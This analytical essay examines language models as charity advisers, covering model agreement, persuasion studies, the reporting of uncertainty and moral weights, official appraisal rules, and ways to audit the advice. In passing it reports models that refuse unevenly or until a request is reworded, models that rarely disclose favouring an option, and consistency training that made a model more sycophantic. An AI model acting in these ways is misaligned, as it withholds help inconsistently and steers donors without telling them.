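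No single company seems to have caused the pattern. Readers of *The AIs seem like EAs* got similar answers from the Chinese models DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. But, as with Fermi estimates, agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. One reader suggested that few people ask where to give without already having a cause in mind, and that most people who write about this question online are close to effective altruism. The models may be repeating the most common answer to an unusual question.

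The neglect of animals doesn't fit either reading well. Many effective altruists consider farm animals a priority, yet most answers left them out. When the January testers asked why, all three models gave figures on the scale of the problem and cited relevant sources. The models could provide this information but left it out when answering someone who had asked how to help animals. Their default answers seem to reflect the best-known part of effective altruism more than a full comparison of causes.

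The first reading is more convincing for choosing a charity within a cause, and the second for choosing the cause itself. Trials can show that one malaria programme averts more deaths than another, but not that a donor should fund malaria programmes rather than a local food bank or help for caged hens. Nor can trials justify the implicit exchange rates between lives in different countries that researchers have tried to measure.

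Models seem to respect limits that donors state. According to one reader, Claude did not bring up effective altruism when asked about *zakat*, the obligatory giving in Islam, because religious rules already restrict such giving. Donors who state no limits are more likely to get the model's default recommendations.

### If millions of donors get the same list

AI answers have reached few donors so far. In the *2026 Donor Trust Report*, 59% of adults surveyed at the end of 2025 said they usually ask questions or look for information before giving. Of those, 7% named AI summaries as an influence, or about 4% of all respondents. If that share grows, advice that is right for each donor individually could be wrong when they all follow it.

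Suppose a million donors each ask a model where to give $100, and all of them choose malaria nets. The first $50 million averts deaths at $5,000 each. The second $50 million pays for nets in places with less malaria, where averting a death costs $10,000. The full $100 million averts 15,000 deaths. If another programme could avert deaths at $7,500 each, sending it the second $50 million would raise the total to about 16,700. The model answers each donor without access to the answers it gave the others.

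Giving to a fund reduces this problem because its staff can see how much each programme still needs. GiveWell raised $616 million in the year to January 2026 and directed $427 million to programmes in 32 countries. It expects to grant more than $1 billion in 2026 and aims to grant at least $2.5 billion in new malaria funding from 2027 to 2032. An extra $100 million would be a large but manageable sum for GiveWell to place. GiveWell's advice to donors also changes. It now recommends its All Grants Fund, while ChatGPT and DeepSeek named its Top Charities Fund in May.

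Giving to a fund does not protect donors from a shared mistake. If GiveWell's estimates of death rates are too high, every donor who follows a model that relies on GiveWell is wrong in the same direction. Checking the model's answer against GiveWell's website would not reveal the mistake.

A shared list also makes it harder for an unknown charity to attract its first donors and pay for the research that might get it listed. Dunckelman and Pfeifer argue that AI is narrowing the ways donors find non-profits. The problem is older than chatbots, though. In a 2024 study described in Giving Compass' *The Search Algorithm Decides Which Nonprofits Survive*, 69% of donors preferred to support local organisations, but more than half had made their latest gift to a national one.

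Software can also spread donations more widely. Alegria and Barnett (2026), in *Using AI to Redirect Donor Support to Smaller Organizations*, describe an experiment in which 291 US donors chose a new non-profit for a $50 gift. Donors who used Giving Compass's search tool were more likely to give locally than those who used general internet tools, and they chose organisations with smaller net assets. The findings cover where the money went and how much donors trusted the sector, but not how much good the gifts did. By GiveWell's estimates, $50 would usually do less good at a small American charity than if spent on malaria nets, so spreading donations more widely is an improvement only if the donor values local giving or the smaller charity is unusually effective.

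### When the adviser is also persuasive

A recommendation affects more money if the model is good at persuading people to follow it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After a text conversation with Claude or a canvasser, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, the canvassers raised about 7 pence more per person and Claude raised about 21 pence more.

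The researchers had instructed Claude to persuade, using concrete facts about what a donation achieves. A donor who asks for neutral advice is in a different situation. Giving away part of a small bonus is also easier than giving away savings. But donors also expect such facts from an adviser, so they may not easily notice when advice turns into fundraising.

In the same researchers' experiments on political opinions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far people changed their minds than the number of accurate claims. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (.05) with participants' sense that the speaker had lied or made things up. If donations work the same way, an invented cost per death averted would persuade people about as well as a real one.

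Persuasion can also move money between charities. In *Increasing effective charitable giving with personalized LLM conversations* (White, Allen and colleagues, 2025), 1,952 people divided $1 between their favourite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation. A personalised conversation with a model increased donations to the foundation by 46.6%, compared with 28.7% for a fixed message written by a model. The conversations also changed people's moral attitudes to giving. This complicates the idea that a model should follow the donor's values. Suppose a model persuades a donor to raise the weight they give to averting a child's death from 40 to 60. The new weight is above the break-even weight of 50 for the nets, so recommending them matches values that the model helped to create.

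Short written appeals have smaller effects. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, asked about 1,300 Americans in two experiments to divide a ten-cent bonus between themselves and six cancer charities, after reading a social media post for each charity. In the first experiment, where people with training in behavioural science wrote the other posts, the average donor gave 52.7% of their donations to charities with posts by GPT-4.5. The share was 55.3% in the second, where members of the public competing for a cash prize wrote the other posts. Tailoring posts to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity raised donations only in the second experiment.

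Many donors dislike such tailoring. *Donor Perceptions of AI* (Chappell and Koshy, 2026) reports that 40.3% of 1,020 US donors surveyed in September 2026 were uncomfortable with appeals personalised by AI, about the same share as in 2024. Being open about the use of AI was very important to 77.0%. Such openness would help with a charity's appeal, but a donor who opens a chat service already knows that the adviser is a machine. The donor doesn't know whether it favours one of the options, and the models that Pradhan and colleagues tested rarely revealed this.

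The effect on giving may not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. A single conversation may therefore change one gift without changing the donor's habits. The effect would last longer if the donor set up a monthly payment during the conversation or consulted the same model before every gift.

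## How advice should state its uncertainty and moral assumptions

Persuasive advice does less harm when the donor can see which guesses and values it depends on. The model's design partly determines how much the donor sees. A model can be designed to decline to recommend, survey the options, make recommendations conditional on the donor's values, or recommend one programme outright.

### Four designs

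Declining to recommend a charity keeps the model's moral weights out of the donor's decision. AskGive, a donor chatbot built on Claude, officially works this way. The BBB Wise Giving Alliance (2025), the charity monitor behind Give.org, opened it to the public in August 2025 after a year of testing. In an FAQ still online in June 2026, the Alliance states that AskGive is not intended to suggest directly which charity to donate to. It also can't answer quantitative questions, such as how many charities in the database work on animal rights.

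In August 2026, BBB Wise Giving Alliance's promotional page, *AskGive*, promised more, offering donors a "perfect charity match", inviting them to ask for charities that do a particular kind of work, and referring to the chatbot's "recommendations". The two descriptions are compatible if AskGive lists charities that fit a cause without ranking them. Donors may still take a short list from a "trusted giving advisor" as advice to choose from it.

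AskGive has a good reason not to rank charities by impact. According to BBB Wise Giving Alliance's *How We Built AskGive*, AskGive draws only on the Alliance's own reports and guidance, and lists its sources below each answer. The reports assess charities on matters such as governance, finances and the accuracy of their appeals. They help donors avoid badly run charities, but they don't estimate the good done per dollar.

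The case against declining is that the donor still has to choose, but with less help. Refusals can also be uneven. The AI Security Institute found that models declined more often for entities they ranked low. Some refusals depend only on wording. QURI's *Introducing Squiggle AI*, a January 2025 post by a group that makes estimation software, describes cases in which Claude was very reluctant to pick the best of several decisions but immediately complied when asked to estimate the impact of each one and rank them.

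A survey of the options gives the donor more information and can include causes that models' default answers leave out, such as farm animals. However, the model still chooses which options to list and how much space to give each. Giving them equal space can also mislead the donor. Bed nets do more good than plain cash transfers under a wide range of moral views, but a survey that gives each a paragraph of benefits and drawbacks hides this.

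A conditional recommendation lists which programme to choose under which values. This separates disagreement about facts from disagreement about values, and donors with different moral weights can use the same answer. The drawback is that the number of cases grows quickly. Three questions of value with two possible answers each produce eight cases, so the model has to select the conditions that matter enough to mention. The donor also has to know or work out what they value.

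An outright recommendation is the easiest to act on. It is also the right choice when the donor's values don't affect the result, as in the comparison between nets and cash, or when the donor has already stated them. In other cases, it applies one moral weight to everybody. The best default is therefore a conditional recommendation that becomes outright when only one condition is left.

### A poor answer and a good one

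A donor with $1 million asks whether to fund bed nets or the livelihood programme from the earlier example. A poor answer might read:

> I recommend bed nets. They are one of the most cost-effective ways to help people, saving a life for about $5,000, and strong evidence supports them. The livelihood programme is also a worthwhile option. These figures are estimates, results can vary with local conditions, and you may wish to consult other sources before deciding.

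The estimate matches the example and the caveats are true. But the donor can't tell how far off the $5,000 might be, where it came from or what moral weight the recommendation assumes. A good answer might read as follows, with invented sources:

> The nets are the better choice if averting a young child's death matters more to you than doubling one person's income for 50 years, and the livelihood programme is better if it matters less. With $1 million, I estimate that the nets would avert about 200 deaths, at $5,000 each (90% interval $1,500 to $16,600), and that the livelihood programme would double income for 10,000 person-years. Protecting a child for a year costs $5, according to the net charity's accounts. I guessed from the national rate that malaria kills 5 in 1,000 children a year, because I found no figure for this district. I assumed that nets reduce those deaths by 20%, a figure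 I took from trials in other countries and lowered by my own judgement. The 10,000 person-years is the livelihood charity's own claim, with no trial behind it. Two of these figures could change the choice. If the death rate is really 2.5 in 1,000, the 50 years becomes 100. If the livelihood programme does no better than plain cash, it provides about 1,500 person-years, and the 50 becomes 7.5. I have counted income in later years the same as income now, and I have left out children who would have got a net anyway. Before you give, it would be worth asking the livelihood charity how it measured its results.

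The good answer is more than three times as long, but a donor who reads only its first paragraph still learns that the choice depends on a value judgment. The 50 is the break-even weight, presented as a question the donor can answer. Each doubt is attached to a number and, where it matters, to its effect on the choice, and there is no general warning that estimates are uncertain.

If the donor had said at the start that a child's life is worth 100 years of doubled income, the first paragraph could simply recommend the nets. The rest should stay the same, because a death rate of 2.5 would make the two programmes equally good for that donor.

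A model can fill in this format badly, for example by labeling a guess as coming from a charity's accounts or by giving a 90% interval that should be twice as wide. The advice should therefore include a note when nobody has corrected an interval against the model's past errors. The format still helps because it gives the donor specific statements to check.

### How people read words, ranges and caveats

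David Budescu and colleagues reported in 2014 that members of the public in 24 countries took phrases from climate reports, such as "very likely", to mean probabilities closer to 50% than intended. Printing the numerical range beside each phrase brought readers closer to the intended meaning. A model that calls nets "very likely" the better choice should therefore also give the percentage.

Advisers can probably give a range without losing much trust. In five experiments published in 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that people noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and its source only slightly less. Most of that loss of trust came from verbal statements of uncertainty, not from numerical ranges. The experiments concerned facts such as unemployment figures, where the ranges were fairly narrow. A range as wide as $1,500 to $16,600 might reduce trust more, perhaps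 justifiably.

Advice that gives a range should also state how likely the range is to contain the true value. GiveWell's ranges for Nigeria, for instance, are 50% intervals, so the true value should fall outside them half the time. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 90% interval would be about 2.4 times as wide. A reader who mistakes the narrower range for a 90% interval will think GiveWell is far more certain than it is.

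Evidence on long caveats is less direct. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that longer explanations made people more confident in language models' answers, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. They tested explanations, not warnings, but the result counts against adding text in the hope of making readers more careful. General caveats are also weak because they apply equally to good and bad estimates. The last sentence of the poor answer would be just as true if the model had invented the cost per death.

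### Advice as a model the donor can edit

Instead of a written answer, a language model can provide a calculation that the donor can change. Squiggle AI does this by having Claude write the estimate in Squiggle, a programming language for calculations with uncertain numbers. The bed net example takes five lines:

```
costPerChild = 2.5 to 10
deathRate = 0.0025 to 0.01
reduction = 0.1 to 0.4
costPerDeathAverted = costPerChild / (deathRate * reduction)
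breakEvenWeight = costPerDeathAverted / 100
```

In Squiggle, "2.5 to 10" stands for a 90% interval. The program draws many values from each interval, and its ranges for the cost per death averted and the break-even weight match those calculated earlier. The 100 in the last line is the livelihood programme's cost per person-year. A donor who finds a better estimate of the death rate can change the second line and rerun the calculation without using the model again, so the model can't change the other inputs to suit the donor.

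Squiggle AI has Claude draft the code, fix errors until the program runs, check the results for suspicious values, and then improve the documentation. The version that QURI described in 2025 used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, usually took 20 seconds to three minutes, and cost $0.10 to $0.35 per run. It didn't search the web, so every input came from the user or the model's memory.

Ozzie Gooen of QURI, the main user of his own tool, reported that it cut the time he needed to build an estimate from two to three hours to 10 to 30 minutes, but this is only his impression. QURI had not measured how good the estimates were, partly because nobody knows the right answers. The about 20 people who attended its workshops strongly preferred the tool to writing code by hand.

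QURI warns users not to trust the default ranges or the main assumptions. It found that the estimates were often highly overconfident, even though its prompts warned against this, and often left out important considerations. Runs on the same question often reached very different results, so QURI recommends generating two to four versions and then adjusting them heavily. A donor who compares versions can spot a doubtful assumption where they disagree, but learns less where they agree, because repeated answers from one model share most of their errors.

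One of QURI's examples compares the good $1 billion would do if spent restoring Notre-Dame cathedral or given to the Against Malaria Foundation. The program's estimates were 8 million quality-adjusted life years (QALYs, years of life weighted by health) for the foundation and 9,000 for the cathedral. If averting a death costs $5,000, the foundation's figure works out to 40 QALYs per death averted, which is plausible for young children. The cathedral's figure depends on converting the benefits of tourism into years of healthy life. Someone who values the cathedral for its own sake would reject that conversion, whatever ranges the estimate used.

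Only people who can read the code can see such choices in it. QURI's programs typically run to 100–200 lines, and QURI acknowledges that explaining them to non-programmers remains a significant challenge. For most donors, it works best to attach the editable version to a written answer like the one above.

### What official guides require

Governments have faced the same design problem for decades, because officials advise ministers who hold different values. British officials must follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) when they propose significant public spending. The US equivalent for regulations is the Office of Management and Budget's Circular A-4. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* recounts that the Biden administration replaced the 2003 version in 2023, and that the Trump administration reinstated it in February 2025.

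| | UK Green Book, 2026 | US Circular A-4, 2003 version |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges | Central estimate with a range, plus break-even values for the preferred option | Formal analysis of uncertainty for rules with yearly effects of $1 billion or more |
| Discount rate | 3% headline rate, lowered from 3.5% in autumn 2026 | Results at both 3% and 7% |
| Distribution | Weighted results beside unweighted ones, where officials use weights | Separate description of who gains and who loses |

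The Green Book comes close to requiring the good answer above. Officials must explain the assumptions behind an estimate and its range, recalculate the result with different inputs, and work out "switching values", the input values at which an option stops being worth its cost or loses to another. They must also correct for optimism by raising estimated costs and lowering estimated benefits, preferably by the average error in their organisation's past forecasts. Conformal recalibration also uses past errors, but it widens the range, whereas the Green Book's correction moves the estimate.

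For distribution, HM Treasury gives a formula:

welfare weight = (national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3

With an exponent of 1.3, an extra pound for a group with half the median income counts as about £2.46. The exponent sets how much more a given sum counts for people with lower incomes, and choosing it is a moral decision as well as an empirical estimate. GiveWell's unit corresponds to an exponent of 1, so a dollar counts ten times as much for someone with a tenth of the income. With an exponent of 1.3, it would count about 20 times as much. Officials who apply weights must also show the unweighted result, so a minister can see how much of the case for a project depends on the weights.

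Two rules limit how a donor can use the Green Book. It defines social value as value to UK residents, so averting a death in Nigeria has no social value in itself. HM Treasury also forbids using summary measures such as benefit-cost ratios to compare proposals with different objectives. Nets and livelihoods have different objectives, so officials are not allowed to use a ratio to choose between them. In government, dividing money between objectives is a political decision.

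### Discount rates as official moral choices

HM Treasury updated the Green Book's approach to discounting on 28 October 2026, cutting the headline British discount rate from 3.5% to 3%, according to the University of York (2026). The cut raises the present value of a £1,000 benefit in 30 years from £356 to £412. A model that learned the old rate in training will still give 3.5% unless it searches for the current one.

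HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), published before the change, breaks the 3.5% into 0.5 points for pure time preference, 1 point for catastrophic and similar risks, and 2 points because people expect to be richer. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), the independent review behind the cut, led by Freeman and Groom, kept the 0.5 points for pure time preference. It lowered expected income growth from 2% to 1.5%, gave more weight to the fact that extra money matters less to richer people, and subtracted half a point for the chance of economic disaster. This came to 1.875%, which the reviewers rounded to 2% after looking at bond yields and other evidence. They then added 1 point for the risk of a typical project.

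The February guidance discounted health benefits at only 1.5% a year, on the grounds that a year of life is worth no less to a richer person. Freeman and Groom recommended 3% for health as well, but only together with a monetary value of health that could rise by about 2% a year. With both, a health benefit in 30 years counts for about 75% as much as the same benefit today. Applying the 3% rate without the rising value would reduce that to 41%.

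The reviewers also wanted officials to stop testing results at different discount rates. For projects lasting more than 50 years, the February guidance required a second calculation without pure time preference, to show how much of the result came from valuing future people's welfare less. Freeman and Groom argue that the appraisal should reflect the Treasury's single best view of social welfare, and that officials should instead list the undiscounted benefits over time so that ministers can discuss fairness separately. This makes sense for a government, which needs its departments to use the same rate. Private donors have no central authority to set a rate for them, so a model should give them the result at more than one rate if their choice depends on the rate.

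Official discount rates in the United States differ widely. At the 2% rate in the 2023 circular, $1,000 in 30 years is worth $552 today. At the 3% and 7% rates in the reinstated version, it is worth $412 and $131. *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, from the White House office that reviews regulations (OIRA), uses 7% to record the costs and savings of regulations under that 2025 executive order.

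Experts don't agree on the right rate either. *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* claims wide expert support for 2%. But one of the nine peer reviewers of the 2023 draft writes in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* that most of the nine thought its main changes on discounting and distribution were ill-advised. A model that justifies a rate by calling it official should therefore name the government and the date. It should probably use neither country's rate for nets in Nigeria. HM Treasury warns that its own rate may not suit overseas aid, because growth and the risk of catastrophe differ between countries.

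### Developers' rules on contested values

Some of the rules that AI developers publish for their models cover contested values. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, compares the model's position to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. Anthropic adds that this does not justify false balance and that Claude should speak plainly where the evidence is clear. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec also told models to describe significant viewpoints fairly and not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda.

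These rules suit conversations about abortion or immigration better than cost-effectiveness estimates. A model that ranks programmes by cost per death averted gives no weight to income, which is a moral assumption even if the model offers no opinion. A developer could address this with a narrower rule, such as requiring the model to state the break-even weight whenever it compares programmes with different kinds of benefit.

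### When the donor is unsure about values

A conditional recommendation assumes that donors know their values, but many are unsure how to weigh saving a life against raising someone's income. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. An adviser can respond by averaging across moral views, splitting the budget or asking the donor more questions.

Averaging treats moral views like forecasts. A donor who thinks weights of 30 and 100 are equally likely to be right has an average weight of 65. That is above the break-even weight of 50, so the nets have more value, at 13,000 units against 10,000.

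The objection is that the answer depends on the unit. If the unit is deaths averted instead of years of doubled income, the same two views value a year of doubled income at 1/30 or 1/100 of a death averted, which averages to about 0.0217. The livelihood programme is then worth about 217 deaths averted and the nets only 200, though neither the donor's views nor the programmes have changed. The first calculation assumes that a year of doubled income matters equally on both views, while the second assumes that averting a death does, and no fact shows which assumption is right.

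Extreme views can also dominate an average. If a donor is 99% sure the weight is 20 but gives a 1% chance to a weight of 5,000, the average is about 70, which favors the nets because of a view the donor almost entirely rejects.

A donor can split the budget without choosing a common unit for the two outcomes. With half the money each, the nets avert 100 deaths and the livelihood programme provides 5,000 person-years. If each death averted counts for 100 units and each person-year for one, the split is worth 15,000 units, compared with 20,000 for the nets alone and 10,000 for livelihoods alone. If each death averted counts for 30, the split is worth 8,000, compared with 6,000 for the nets and 10,000 for livelihoods. Under either weight, the split avoids the worst result but also rules out the best.

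The shares in an equal split are also arbitrary, because they depend on how the model draws up its list. If it lists two health programmes and one for livelihoods, health gets two thirds of the money. If it lists one of each, health gets half, though the donor's values are the same. Splitting is easier to justify for very large sums, when each programme's effect per dollar falls as it receives more.

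Asking donors for their moral weights leaves the decision with them, but they may have no stable answer. GiveWell, which works on these questions full time, more than doubled its weight for a child's death after surveying other people. The question can also influence the answer. If the model asks whether a child's life is worth more than 50 years of doubled income, the 50 may act as an anchor, but if it asks for a number without any context, many donors won't know where to begin. It could ask for a rough range first and mention the break-even weight only afterwards. When advising an official, the model should instead ask which values the department has adopted, because the money belongs to other people and they bear the consequences.

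Donors don't have to settle on an exact weight. If a donor's range is 80 to 150, the nets are the better choice throughout, and the model doesn't need to ask for a narrower range. If the range is 45 to 60, either option could be better, but the choice matters less by the donor's own values. At a weight of 60, choosing the livelihood programme would lose a sixth of the nets' value, and at 45, choosing the nets would lose a tenth of the livelihood programme's value. A twofold error in the malaria death rate would matter more for that donor, so a better estimate of the rate would probably help more than further thought about the weight.

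## How the advice could be checked

Funding the bed nets would not reveal whether the advice to fund them was right. Someone could count the children who died in the district afterwards, but not those who would have died without the nets. A controlled trial can estimate that number, but it has to be very large because deaths are rare. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 5 to 4 deaths per 1,000 children a year, researchers would need to follow about 70,000 children with nets and 70,000 without, and more if they assigned nets by village. Few programmes get such a trial, so nobody observes the true cost-effectiveness of most programmes.

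An auditor can still test parts of the advice, although each test lets some faults through.

| What to test | Method | Example of a fault that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Ask for figures with known answers, or for trial results that nobody has published yet | A bad guess about what another funder would have done |
| Stability | Repeat the question with a different order, wording, number or asker | A wrong death rate that the model gives every time |
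| Values | Vary one outcome until the recommendation changes, and work out the moral weight | A consistent weight applied to wrong facts |
| Whole analyses | Have the model redo a published estimate without seeing the result | A mistake that the published estimate also contains |

### Forecasts of unpublished trial results

A funder often has to guess a programme's effect before anyone has measured it. Asking a model to forecast trial results directly tests that skill, and the model can't have memorised a result that did not exist when its developer trained it.

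In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) matched plans that researchers had registered for their studies, nearly all randomised trials, to papers first released in 2026. Six models forecast the effects from the plans, without web search. Vivalt measures effects in standard deviations (SD), which describe how much individuals differ. If test scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is 2 points.

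The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions about 21 papers released since May 2026. Its median error was 0.053 SD. Using the average effect in the other papers as the forecast would have given a median error of 0.082 SD.

The errors are small partly because the effects are small. Always forecasting zero gives a mean squared error of 0.040, so the typical effect, by that measure, is √0.040, or 0.20 SD. Astra's mean squared error was 0.021, which makes its typical error about 0.15 SD. Some of this error is chance variation in the trials. On the questions where Vivalt could subtract that variation, the typical error was about 0.12 SD. An error of that size matters to a donor. If a model forecasts an effect of 0.20 SD and the true effect is 0.08 SD, the programme is 40% as cost-effective as the forecast implies. A few badly forecast papers account for much of the squared error, though,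 and most forecasts were closer than the typical error suggests.

The models also gave 80% intervals. Those from five of the models contained between 74.7% and 82.9% of the results, and those from the oldest, GPT-5.1, contained 65.3%. This coverage is much better than in most of the tests described earlier. The prompts included instructions to allow for chance variation in the trial as well as the model's own uncertainty, which may have helped. Most effects in economics also fall within a narrow band near zero, whereas costs and death rates can differ by orders of magnitude, so good intervals for trial effects don't imply good intervals for costs or death rates.

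A donor's questions are probably harder than the study's. Models wrote 14,103 questions from the plans, but only 1,459 met the study's criteria, which included having a reported result that matched closely enough. The plans were also unusually detailed, and longer plans tended to go with better forecasts, so a donor may get a better forecast by pasting in the charity's full description of the programme than by naming it in one line. Vivalt did not ask human experts the same questions, so the study doesn't show whether a donor would do better to ask an expert.

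Earlier results were less encouraging. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) covers 276 field experiments published between 2000 and 2024. The system's accuracy was close to zero on 18% of the conclusions, even though the models may have been trained on some of the papers. Random guesses would have been right some of the time, so accuracy near zero suggests that the models consistently made the same wrong prediction about each of these conclusions. Asking them again would not reveal the error.

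Some researchers have a model play the part of each participant and add up the responses. Vivalt cites work by Ashokkumar and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2026, that predicted experimental results this way, mainly for surveys in psychology and political science. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) reports an attempt to do the same for two field trials that promoted COVID-19 vaccination, one in rural Ghana and one in Sweden. The simulated participants did not reproduce how the interventions changed behaviour. Models with extra training on a pilot sample could predict individual decisions only in Sweden, where the questionnaire asked about attitudes to vaccination. An ordinary regression on the same attitude questions improved the trial's precision about as much as these models did. Charities often work in places more like rural Ghana, where such data are scarce.

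### Keeping the answers out of the test

A model will look like a good forecaster if its training data included the answer. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a test based on biomedical studies, reports that telling models to ignore everything after a certain date does not solve this problem, because they still use later information. The test includes only papers that first appeared after June 2026, the latest date covered by any tested model's training data. The researchers also excluded 95 candidate papers because earlier versions were already online.

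Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures of the results in talks, authors' web pages and news reports, and asked the models to flag any result they recalled. The models flagged none in the final sample, but some in papers that the search had already excluded. In a further check, Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those each model had forecast best, since leaked results should be among them. The models still beat the average-effect benchmark on the rest.

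Another test is to compare models' scores on questions from before and after the cutoff. *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026) measures how often models rank a drug target that reached a clinical trial above one that did not. When the models had no access to retrieved documents, their score after the cutoff was only 0.007 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference that chance could explain. Older questions therefore don't always inflate a model's score. But companies sometimes announce trials long before they start, so a model may have known about some of the later trials.

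A foundation can draw many private test questions from its grantees' unpublished reports, such as how many children a programme reached and at what cost. It should turn off web search during the test if the figures are due to appear online, and should not publish the questions afterwards, because the next model may be trained on them.

### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a foundation asks for 90% intervals on 20 such questions. A well-calibrated adviser's intervals would contain the true answer 18 times on average, and 15 or fewer times only 4.3% of the time. A test that fails a well-calibrated adviser no more than 5% of the time would therefore fail anyone who scores 15 or fewer.

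An adviser whose intervals cover only 75% of true values misses two and a half times as often as it should, but it would still pass this test about 41% of the time. The next table shows how much more a longer test detects.

| Questions | Fail at or below | Chance of failing with 90% coverage | With 85% coverage | With 75% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 correct | 4.3% | 17% | 59% |
| 50 | 40 correct | 2.5% | 21% | 84% |
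| 100 | 84 correct | 4.0% | 43% | 99% |

A test with 100 questions would clearly detect coverage of 75%, but it would miss a shortfall of five points more than half the time. Passing a short test is therefore weak evidence of calibration.

These figures assume that the questions are independent, but twenty questions about one country's health survey are not, because one wrong belief about that country could make many of the answers wrong. Vivalt's 862 questions for GPT-6 Astra come from 21 papers, or about 41 per paper. If the errors within a paper had a correlation of 0.3, the 862 questions would be equivalent to only about 66 independent ones, by the formula used earlier for repeated answers. A foundation should therefore draw its questions from many programmes and countries.

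### Changes that should and should not matter

Stability tests don't require a known answer. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that many faults can be found only by comparing answers to related questions. Some changes to a question should leave the answer the same (invariance), while others should change it in a predictable way (equivariance). The table applies both ideas to the choice between nets and livelihoods.

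| Change to the question | Correct response |
|---|---|
| List the livelihood programme first | Same recommendation |
| Ask as a critic of bed nets instead of a supporter | Same estimate and recommendation |
| Mention a number from a lottery ticket | Same estimate, so an anchoring index of 0 |
| Halve the malaria death rate | Cost per death averted doubles |
| Double a small budget | Twice as many deaths averted, at the same cost each |
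| State a moral weight of 30 instead of 100 | Livelihoods instead of nets |

An auditor needs the last three rows because a model that always recommends nets at $5,000 per death averted would pass all the others. Pres and colleagues similarly argue that a developer who rewards consistency in training must also reward correct answers. They cite an experiment in which training for consistency made a model more sycophantic.

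A model's answers vary somewhat even when the question stays the same, so the auditor has to ask each version of the question many times in new conversations. Suppose a model recommends nets in 45 of 50 conversations when they come first in the question and in 30 of 50 when they come second. The 30-percentage-point gap is more than three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 10 conversations per version, counts of 9 and 6 would give the same gap, but it would be only about one and a half times its standard error. The auditor should also record refusals, as the AI Security Institute did when it counted how many attempts it took to get an answer.

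Stable answers can still be wrong. When Vivalt repeated identical requests, GPT-6 Astra's forecasts varied by an average of 0.011 SD, while their average error was 0.098 SD. The variation between runs was about a ninth of the error, so a donor who took it as the margin of error would be far too confident.

### Working out the moral weight from the answers

An auditor can find the weight a model applies by holding one outcome fixed and varying the other. The auditor states in the prompt that the nets will avert 200 deaths and that the livelihood programme will double income for some number of person-years. If the model picks nets when that number is 10,000 and livelihoods when it is 20,000, its weight for a death averted is between 50 and 100 person-years of doubled income.

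Each further question can halve the remaining range on a logarithmic scale. Starting from a range of 1 to 256, three questions narrow the weight to within a factor of 2 and five to within about 20%. If the model's choices vary, the auditor has to repeat each question and look for the point at which the model picks each programme half the time.

In a separate conversation, the auditor asks the model what weight it would use. If the answer is 100 but the model's recommendation switches to livelihoods at 6,000 person-years, the switch implies a weight of 30. A donor who relied on the stated weight would then misunderstand the recommendation.

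The prompt has to describe the outcomes as certain, because if the model discounts the livelihood charity's claims by half, a weight of 60 will look like 120. The auditor should also repeat the test at different scales, say with 50 deaths and 800. If the implied weight changes with the scale, no single weight describes the model's choices. Even if the stated and implied weights match perfectly, the weight may still not suit a particular donor.

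### Redoing a published analysis

A model may do each part of an estimate well in isolation and still produce a poor estimate. Having it redo a published cost-effectiveness analysis tests the parts together, as well as its choice of which steps to include.

Tim Reason and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 could rebuild two published cost-effectiveness models of cancer treatments. The researchers described the structure, assumptions and inputs in detail, and the programs that GPT-4 wrote without errors came within 1% of the published results. Because experts had already designed the calculations, the result doesn't show that GPT-4 would have chosen a sound design or found the right inputs itself, which is what a donor asks of a model.

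Models do much worse when they have to find the method themselves, at least in machine learning research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents tried to match the improvement from a new training technique without having seen the paper about it. The best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time. Inventing a technique is harder than estimating the effect of bed nets, so the result is only a loose guide to how a model would do on a charity analysis.

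A check has to compare the inputs as well as the totals, because differences in the inputs can cancel out. The next table compares GiveWell's calculation for Nigeria with a hypothetical attempt by a model to redo it.

| Input | GiveWell | Model | Effect on cost per death averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per child reached | $20.20 | $10.10 | × 0.50 |
| Children who would have had a net anyway | 22% | Left out | × 0.78 |
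| Years of protection | 1.2 | 2 | × 0.60 |
| Malaria deaths per 1,000 children a year | 6.8 | 3.4 | × 2.00 |
| Reduction in those deaths | 55% | 22% | × 2.50 |

The five effects multiply to 1.17, so the model's cost per death averted is only 17% higher than GiveWell's, although every input is different. The last column shows the auditor where to look first. Leaving out the children who would have had a net anyway is a mistake, but the lower death rate might come from a newer survey, in which case GiveWell's figure could need updating.

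Analysts also differ from one another. In a 2018 study, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same football data and asked whether referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Ideally, a second analyst would also redo the charity estimate, to show how much disagreement between analysts is normal.

GiveWell's calculations for bed nets are a poor choice for this test because they are prominent online, so a model may remember the result. A recent analysis of a less familiar programme is better, and an unpublished one is better still.

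### Who grades the answers

Someone has to decide whether a missing step is serious and whether a source is good enough. Another language model can do this cheaply, but it may rate answers like its own too highly.

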